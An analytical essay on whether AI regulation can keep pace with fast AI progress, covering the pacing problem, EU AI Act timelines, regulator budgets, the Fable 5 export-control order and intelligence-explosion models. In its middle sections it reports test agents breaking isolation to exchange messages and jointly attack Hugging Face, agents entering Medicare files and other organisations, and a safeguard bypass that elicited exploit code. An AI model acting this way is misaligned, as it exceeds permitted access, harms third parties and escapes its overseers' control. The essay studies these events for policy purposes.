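# Can regulation keep pace with AI that outruns human regulators?

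## What does it mean for regulation to keep pace with AI?

Regulation means setting binding rules for an activity, checking whether people follow them and penalising those who do not. Legislatures, agencies and courts share this work, and they usually move more slowly than the industries they oversee. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this lag more serious because the technology may come to develop and act much faster than people can. If it does, it is unclear whether any process that moves at the speed of human judgment could still govern it.

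People ask this about AI partly because it changes so fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, the best systems improve significantly from one month to the next, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The most capable general models at a given time are called frontier models. They are commonly measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours.

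AI can also contribute to its own improvement. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes the technology critics Aza Raskin and Tristan Harris: "nukes don't make stronger nukes, but AI makes stronger AI". According to Kornbluh's opinion piece *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. This report is second-hand and concerns a single company, but it describes an early form of what theorists call an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. The end point they usually have in mind is superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all cognitive work.

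Many people who work on regulation doubt that it can keep pace with AI. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said in June 2026 that "Legislation will never keep up", as Financial Planning Today reported. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI development to outstrip governments' regulatory capacity within a decade. One respondent objected that the claim that regulation lags is old and not true everywhere, and that people misunderstand what regulation is for. In this respondent's view, regulation states the values a technology has to meet and need not chase the technology. Which view is right depends a good deal on what "keeping pace" means.

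### The regulatory cycle

Regulation typically follows a cycle in which people notice a problem, work out what causes it, decide whether to act, write a rule, enforce it and later revise it. The steps take time for different reasons, and some of the delay is deliberate.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread across everyone. Regulators are therefore slow to notice the harms, and this delay is unintended and protects no one.

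Understanding the facts takes even longer. In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland explains that legislators turn shared principles into statutes, regulators elaborate the statutes into detailed rules, and judges apply the rules to disputes. All of them go wrong if they misread the facts. When scientists propose a new cause of harm, honest disagreement follows, and firms with products at stake add their own objections. Some of the resulting delay is a safeguard, because demanding evidence protects people from restrictions based on a false alarm. It also lowers the risk of locking early assumptions into law, which Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) raise for emerging technologies in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*.

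The decision to act is slow mainly because it is political. Hadfield and Clark (2026) stress in *Regulatory Markets* that many choices about AI are value judgments, such as how much risk to jobs, health or political stability a society should accept in return for efficiency and innovation. Democracies settle such trade-offs through elected bodies that must bargain and answer to voters. A faster method would have to exclude most of these representatives and voters.

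Agencies then write the detailed rules. They commonly publish a draft and consult on it so that people who will live under the rule, and people who know the technology, can point out mistakes. Lawmakers can shorten this step without giving up every protection. In the European Union (EU), for instance, a law may empower the European Commission to amend its less essential parts by "delegated act", without the full legislative procedure. According to Verfassungsblog, the drawback is that the Commission then decides without the active approval of the Parliament and the Council, though either body can still block a delegated act by objecting to it.

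Enforcement requires inspectors, evidence and often a court case. Judicial review, in which a court checks whether an agency had the power to do what it did, can delay a sound rule for years, but it also stops officials from exceeding their authority or punishing the wrong party. Governments most often neglect the revision step, since statutes stay in force by default after the conditions they addressed have changed. Marchant's remedies include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and compulsory periodic reviews.

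A government can act on frontier models very quickly when it skips most of the cycle, as the US did in 2026. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department invoked national security in June and used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI, another leading developer, to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, regard this style of regulation as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

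### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the lag between a change in technology and the law's response to it. Marchant and colleagues produced what is now the usual reference for the term. In a chapter of that work, Marchant finds that computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under none.

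In an early example from information technology, lawmakers wrote privacy rules around the practices of the day, and those practices changed until the wording no longer covered them. Marchant also describes a change that lawmakers had every reason to expect. The US Congress tied legal duties on air quality to the existing ozone limit, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that limit periodically. Congress made no provision for the update, and once it happened, enforcing the duties as written would have been absurd.

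David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

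For example, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s. By then millions of people drove, and whole industries had an interest in keeping them driving.

The dilemma overlaps with the pacing problem but is distinct from it, though a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) treats it as simply a restatement. A legislature that could pass a well-drafted statute in a single afternoon would have almost no pacing problem. But in 1920 it would still have had no evidence linking exhaust to smog, and in 1955 it would still have faced the entrenched interests of a country built around the car.

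*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about four decades of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and finds that the bleakest reading of the dilemma is wrong. Regulators eventually cleaned up cars, and in many such cases they had an advantage because even a new technology often does its damage through familiar pollutants whose behaviour scientists can predict. Little was known about rare disasters in nuclear power and civil aviation, but control was strong because a limited number of operators ran the systems and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Early research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, went ahead only after a moratorium and a review of the risks.

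The same article puts AI in a group that is harder to regulate, alongside synthetic biology and nanotechnology. These are loosely bounded collections of capabilities whose risks depend heavily on how people use them, so knowledge and control are both weak. That judgment predates today's frontier models and may now need to be made separately for development and use. A small number of foundation models, the general models on which other products run, now underpin a wide range of applications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Regulators may therefore have a few points of control over how these models are developed, somewhat as they do with nuclear plants, but far fewer over how they are used.

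### Three gaps

Complaints that regulators cannot keep up with AI often run together three different shortfalls.

The pacing problem describes the rule gap, in which people write rules more slowly than the technology changes. Some current rules require special precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's results by using more computing power when it runs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may weaken such thresholds. The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, from September 2026, draws on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. It describes the gap between policymaking and the technology as one of the widest ever.

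A reaction gap opens when a running system acts faster than a person can respond. It would exist even if technical progress stopped. AI systems are valuable partly because they process large quantities of data far faster than people do, so a human supervisor may learn of a harmful sequence of actions only after it is over.

The understanding gap is the inability of regulators to grasp what they regulate. Part of it is a shortage of expertise, which better pay and recruitment would help to address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all. The rest of the gap is harder to close because developers do not fully understand their systems either. Hadfield and Clark explain that in machine learning, people write the procedure by which a system learns from data, and that procedure produces the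 rules the system follows. Large models contain billions or even trillions of learned numerical values, and developers cannot test them in every way customers will use them. This makes it difficult to establish a system's alignment, the degree to which it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Checking alignment is harder still when a system is meant to exceed human ability.

Progress on any one of these gaps can leave the other two as wide as before:

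- Suppose a financial regulator could rewrite its rules on automated trading overnight. A system that malfunctioned at ten in the morning might still do its damage before anyone had read the first alert, and the rule issued that evening would rest on a guess about the cause.
- Suppose instead that an automatic cut-off halts the trading system within a fraction of a second of its crossing a limit. The cut-off works only for the limit that somebody specified. If that limit dates from an earlier generation of systems, a new kind of harmful trading can pass beneath it, and the speed of the cut-off will not help anyone understand what happened.
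- Hadfield and Clark describe a lending model so simple that anyone can read it, with one weight each for age, gender and credit score, plus a constant. A regulator could see at once that it marked applicants down for their gender. If no law yet covered automated lending, she would have to wait for one, while the model went on refusing applications faster than her staff could review them.

A remedy for one gap is a poor answer to someone worried about another. Delegated acts speed up rule-writing, and recruiting technical staff improves regulators' understanding. Proposals for AI overseers, systems that would monitor or restrain other AI on a regulator's behalf, respond to the reaction gap, though their supporters often hope the systems will do more than close it.

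### A standard for keeping pace

*The Moral Check* (2026) defines the ideal as automated checks and machine-readable ethical constraints that run at the same cycle speed as AI deployment, a standard that ordinary lawmaking cannot meet.

Regulation probably doesn't need to keep pace with AI, because much law works without following technical change closely. A numerical speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an "unreasonable rate of speed" is a standard, which can apply to vehicles its drafters never imagined. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses this distinction, from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, to argue that courts applying broad wording will typically respond sooner than legislatures when facts change quickly. But a standard gives less warning of what the law forbids and costs more to apply in each case. Courts also usually act after the damage is done, which is tolerable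 only if someone can still repair it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it as a success when regulation lags behind a technology and then catches up, but only if nature can withstand the delay without collapsing suddenly or permanently. This condition suggests that regulation keeps pace if it prevents irreversible harm, a lower and more useful bar that fits the history of the car.

Regulation keeps pace with AI if someone with authority responds to the first usable sign of danger and stops the harm before it becomes irreversible, even if the rules are years out of date in other respects. Some harms give no usable warning, so protection against them has to be in place beforehand, as it is in nuclear plants and aircraft. For AI, that protection is a guardrail, a limit that people set in advance on what a system may do or decide.

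Collingridge mostly advised lengthening the first interval. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted decisions that people could later correct, technologies that tolerate mistakes, and several options kept open at once. He preferred many small installations to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Under this approach, a slow regulator can still be adequate as long as the technology remains easy to change.

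Under the lower bar, regulation keeps pace if it prevents irreversible harm. Deaths from smog are permanent even if the air later clears, so "irreversible" here has to mean harm that a society cannot recover from or put right. It also has to include losing the ability to correct course, since a technology can become so embedded that no later government can realistically change it. Regulation could meet this standard and still permit years of serious injury, so the standard is only a minimum.

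The most awkward difficulty is that officials need to know in advance which harms are irreversible, which is the kind of early knowledge Collingridge thought they would lack. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that even a few decades without catastrophe may be too short to show that anyone has managed a rare but extreme risk well, and that in the most uncertain cases people may simply have been lucky.

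## How far behind is regulation now?

The EU's AI Act gives the clearest measure of the lag because it was the first comprehensive law on AI and each stage has a public date. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024 after long negotiation and revision (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Even then it bound hardly anyone, because its duties take effect in stages. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives most of the later dates.

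| Stage of the EU AI Act | Date | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| First bans apply, including one on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 1,383 |
| Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 1,564 |
| Commission gains the power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 |
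| High-risk duties begin for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2,416 |
| High-risk duties begin for products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | 2,660 |

The EU postponed both high-risk dates through the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its recitals, the reasons were the late arrival of harmonised standards (technical specifications that firms can follow to show compliance) and delays in setting up national authorities. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), dated 3 December, gives the same two dates, so they had not changed again by then.

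According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a CV-sorting tool that first went on sale in November 2027, before the duties begin, and they would not apply to it until the maker significantly redesigned it.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). Some states have gone further, but slowly. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits under Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028.

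These dates understate the lag in one respect, because a law can be out of date on the day it first applies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this has happened with AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals through their own actions with little human oversight. The drafters of the AI Act tacitly assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that it is clear who is responsible for what. Agents fit none of these assumptions well, and many do not count as high-risk under the Act. Late in the negotiations, the drafters added separate rules for general-purpose models, and the voluntary code of practice under those rules includes extensive precautions against misuse. The law therefore partly covers an agent built on one of the largest models, but the rules apply mainly to the company that made the model and much less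 to whoever deploys the agent.

### How much AI changed in 1,198 days

The Act entered into force 1,198 days after it was proposed. METR estimated that AI's 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, over 2019–2025. At that rate, it would have doubled 5.8 times while the Act was pending, growing about 55-fold (2^(1,198/207) ≈ 55).

Later estimates show faster growth. The UK AI Security Institute, in May 2026, and Anthropic, in June, both estimated that time horizons double about every four months, although the institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that pace, time horizons double nearly ten times in 1,198 days, growing about 900-fold.

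The 55-fold figure is the better estimate of what happened while the EU was legislating, because those years fall inside the period METR measured. The 900-fold figure applies to a law proposed today, if it takes as long to pass and the faster trend holds. Starting from one-hour tasks, 55-fold growth leads to tasks of about seven working days, and 900-fold growth to more than five months of full-time work. These multiples depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, before a correction that lowered some recent values. At that rate, the multiple would be about 11,000.

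A time horizon measures how long a task is, but the danger depends on what the task is and who is asking for it. A model that can do a week of bookkeeping has a much longer horizon than a predecessor that could do only an hour of it, yet it threatens almost nobody. The growth in time horizons therefore doesn't mean that AI became 55 times as dangerous while the EU was drafting.

Safeguards can also make models with the same capabilities differ in risk. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. The company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with automated filters that block requests to find or exploit such flaws, so releasing it clearly carries a different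 risk.

A long time horizon doesn't imply reliability either, because at a 50% success threshold the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. An attacker can often tolerate failed attempts because one success is enough, but a hospital cannot. Gardhouse and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. It found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console.

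Risk can also rise faster than the horizon. If a cyberattack needs 20 hours of sustained work, a model that can manage five hours may be nearly useless for it, while a model that can manage 40 may be enough. The horizon grows eightfold, but the chance of a successful attack goes from almost nothing to something serious. The multiples therefore show how quickly the technology can change while lawmakers work on a law, but they are a poor guide to how much harm the delay allows. METR also says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

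### How long incidents took to come to light

Regulators can act on a sign of danger only after they learn of it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed. A legal duty to report promptly would shorten only the time between a company discovering an incident and telling the government, so how much it would have helped here depends on how many of the 84 days came after OpenAI noticed.

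The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, became public much sooner. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability at the time. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

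At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Anadolu Agency traces the earliest of the faulty tests to April, about three months before the announcement.

These cases are too few to support an average, and they probably make the system look faster than it is, because nobody can calculate the delay for an incident that has not yet surfaced. In each case, the companies involved provided the information. That may change in Europe, where the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, just after these events. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the Commission's AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission can now request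 information, examine models, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to McNeil. These measures help officials who already suspect a problem, but officials who don't still depend on somebody coming forward.

### Staff and budgets

The EU AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Euronews (2024) reported that in early 2024 the Commission expected the office to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from within the Commission, and planned no extra money for it in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff across six units, several of which promote AI in areas such as robotics and health and do no enforcement. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member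 of the European Parliament that the total was more than 140. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that just over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The office gained another 38 people when enforcement began, which would bring it to about 180 if none of them were included in the earlier figure.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body and cannot fine anyone or order a model off the market. It tests models under access agreements with the developers. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, says in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute's funding will not grow with its work, as DSIT has allotted it £66 million in its research budget for 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30.

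The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding, notes that NIST received $1.85 billion the year before, including $10 million for CAISI. The $10 million was a maximum, since the official explanation of the budget, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, allows "up to" that amount. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's current funding at $11 million and proposes raising it to $28 million in fiscal 2027.

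By comparison, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau is asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, according to S&P Global. The comparison is inexact because the bureau polices many goods besides AI. But its head told Congress that it relies on CAISI to assess frontier models. The US government therefore spends far more on enforcing export controls than on assessing whether a model is dangerous, and that imbalance mattered in June.

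### The Fable 5 shutdown

The export controls of June 2026 show how fast a government can move when it already has the legal power. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. It barred every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the news the same evening and called the controls Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. They were the first known American use of export controls against a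 particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department acted this quickly by using an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had gone through no interagency review. He said such letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

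It is hard to tell whether the order was justified. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Kessler said the government had assessed the risks itself, but by Anthropic's account the letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders cannot compare the two positions. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a product from a very large number of users without removing the capability it was worried about.

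The government took longer to reverse the order. On 26 June, two weeks after issuing it, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, the Commerce Secretary tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security problems proactively.

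By the standard of preventing irreversible harm, this counts in favour of human regulators. Someone with authority responded unusually quickly to an early warning, and the government was able to undo the decision within three weeks. But the method worked because an American company ran the models on computers it could control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the learned values that make it work, the government cannot recall the copies by sending a letter.

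Politicians of both parties were uneasy about it too. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing transparent rules for everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Anthropic wants a durable and transparent process written into regulation, and points out that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they act. Without one, officials can act quickly with little idea whether they are acting on the right case.

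### Is the lag a political choice?

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments already have the means to control the most dangerous AI and lack only the will. Writing in Persuasion, he points out that one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced chips, that one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them, and that satellites can easily spot the data centres. He wants an international ban on superintelligence, but his claim about governments' capacity can be judged separately. If he is right, regulation should start to catch up whenever politicians want it to.

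Regulation sometimes does keep pace. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the EU's institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the regulation was in force by late July, about eight months after the proposal. The original Act took more than three years. The new regulation also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The Fable 5 order came three days after the models' release.

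These cases show that parliaments and agencies can vary how fast they act, but they were comparatively easy cases. Postponing a duty or switching off a product takes much less knowledge than writing a workable safety standard for an unfamiliar system, and few people will defend the images that the new ban covers.

The argument that regulation lags by choice is strongest on funding. The think tank IFP estimates that the US could give CAISI the capacity it needs for the price of one F-35A fighter jet. Congress could appropriate the money, or the administration could take it from existing NIST and Commerce funds. FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". When the sum is this small and the administration's own adviser agrees that more money would help, it is difficult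 to blame the shortage on the nature of human institutions.

Some rules are missing because officials chose not to write them. When asked in July whether his bureau should write more rules ahead of time, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be wrong, but a rule left unwritten for that reason is not evidence that regulators can't keep up with the technology.

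Hiring is a more mixed case. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states. Europe's governments collectively chose these constraints and could remove them, but reforming EU pay or recruitment would require the same slow bargaining as any other law. No single official can remove them, so even a determined head of the AI Office would have to treat them as fixed.

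Alan Rusbridger is more pessimistic. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, he argues that lawmakers do not understand the technology well enough to oversee it, and recalls that before the crash of 2008 almost all the experts on financial derivatives worked at the firms that were losing control of them. His evidence on AI itself is thin. He asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one. Lawmakers who are not chemists or engineers oversee medicines and aircraft through agencies that employ such experts. The AI Security Institute has technical staff, which suggests that a government can do the same for AI if it pays for it.

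Regulators also lack some knowledge because nobody has it yet. Miotti himself cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. A regulator with an unlimited budget could hire the best researchers in the field and still not understand the rest. Even with more political will, the EU's drafters could not have known in 2021 how companies would be using agents five years later, although broader wording might have left more room to cover them.

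Miotti also expects the choice to be temporary. He thinks that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could within a few years let projects too small to monitor build superintelligence. If so, a government that delays now for political reasons may later have no effective way to act.

Judging by the evidence from 2026, most of the measurable lag is a matter of choice. Governments chose the small budgets and voluntary testing, and they could have required faster incident reporting. Europe's postponed duties are also partly a choice, since lawmakers might have pressed for the standards sooner. Speed of reaction is harder to legislate for. Even if Hugging Face had called a well-funded regulator on the day it disclosed the attack, the regulator would have learned of it three days after it ended.

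## Could AI progress outrun any human regulatory process?

Larger budgets and faster reporting would shrink most of the lag that regulators showed in 2026. A more pessimistic argument holds that such efforts will eventually stop helping, because AI will improve so fast that any process run by people is too slow. It has four premises:

1. AI can take over AI research, and once it does much of the work, each improvement speeds up the next.
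2. Human deliberation has a minimum duration, however hard people try to hurry it.
3. Irreversible harm can happen within a single regulatory cycle.
4. Rules that people write in advance will not cover what emerges.

If all four premises are true, regulation fails even the modest standard of preventing irreversible harm. The argument depends on the premise about advance rules because officials who already have a suitable rule and the power to apply it can skip most of the cycle.

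The idea that AI research could speed itself up dates back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine than itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", but disputes the "unquestionably". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name "Singularity" for this event in a 1993 essay. He expected it between 2005 and 2030 (Noahpinion, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). He also thought that people's existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point, which is an early form of the worry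 about writing rules in advance.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that people's ability to respond would depend on the speed of the takeoff, his term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff, which he thought unlikely, would last decades or centuries and give societies time to train experts and build new institutions. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, would let people react but give them little chance to study the problem or test a solution. A fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, would leave no time to deliberate, so the outcome would depend on preparations already made.

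In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse rely on a less extreme assumption. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At ten times the historical pace, the three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima would have shrunk to less than four months. Governments would have had to make the same decisions about nuclear weapons in that time, with institutions that had not sped up to match.

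### The feedback mechanism

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort each further improvement takes. While people supply nearly all the effort, progress depends on their number and skill. Once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows as the system improves. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. Doubling times keep shrinking only if recalcitrance falls or effort grows more than proportionally.

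Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* likewise identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Neither version is easy to measure, because nobody has a good unit for intelligence or design effort.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a version that companies could measure. They start from algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If efficiency triples, developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms.

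The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Growth in efficiency speeds up by itself, with no extra people or chips, when

(effect of efficiency on discovery) + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The first term measures how existing efficiency directly affects the rate of new discoveries. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this term is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product in brackets measures the feedback loop through AI. Growth is exponential if the total is 1. Below 1, growth slows unless somebody adds more researchers or computing power. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, since machines could take over all AI research and still run into diminishing returns.

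### A toy case

Suppose that AI capability, on some measure, doubles in four months and that each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second doubling takes 3.2 months, the third 2.56, and so on. The total time approaches a limit:

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

An agency that began a 24-month rulemaking on the first day of the series would publish its rule four months after the series ended. After 12 months, capability would have grown about 16-fold, and the draft rule might still look reasonable. After 18 months, capability would have grown more than a thousandfold.

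No physical process can keep doubling forever. A blog series on the Singularity from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy rejects literally infinite growth for machine intelligence. Growth must eventually hit a bottleneck, and the dispute is about when. If the bottleneck comes after three doublings, AI will be eight times as capable after about ten months, and the agency will still have something recognisable to regulate. If it comes after fifteen, AI will be about 33,000 times as capable, with more than four months of the rulemaking left.

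The outcome is also very sensitive to the ratio between one doubling time and the next. The table keeps the first doubling time at four months and changes only that ratio. The elasticities assume that algorithmic efficiency is what doubles, so the total elasticity equals 1 − log₂(ratio).

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Total elasticity | Growth over a 24-month rulemaking |
|---|---|---|
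| 0.8 | 1.32 | No limit (series ends at 20 months) |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | About 124-fold |
| 1 | 1.00 | 64-fold |
| 1.1 | 0.86 | About 30-fold |

Economists care most about whether the elasticity is above or below 1, because that decides whether growth could run away. This matters less to the agency, because capability grows about 30-fold while officials write one rule even when the feedback is fading and each doubling takes longer than the last. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, describes a similar result from a note on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In that note's model, full automation of AI research yields 3.5 years of progress in the first year, although the feedback is too weak for runaway growth. The number depends on one person's guesses about the parameters, so only the direction of the result deserves much weight.

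### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, extrapolates the company's data to Claude leading its research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI building better AI.)

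METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's work is going, which the share of work that Claude leads doesn't show. It is the first-hand source for the doubling of pace that Kornbluh reported. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

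The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

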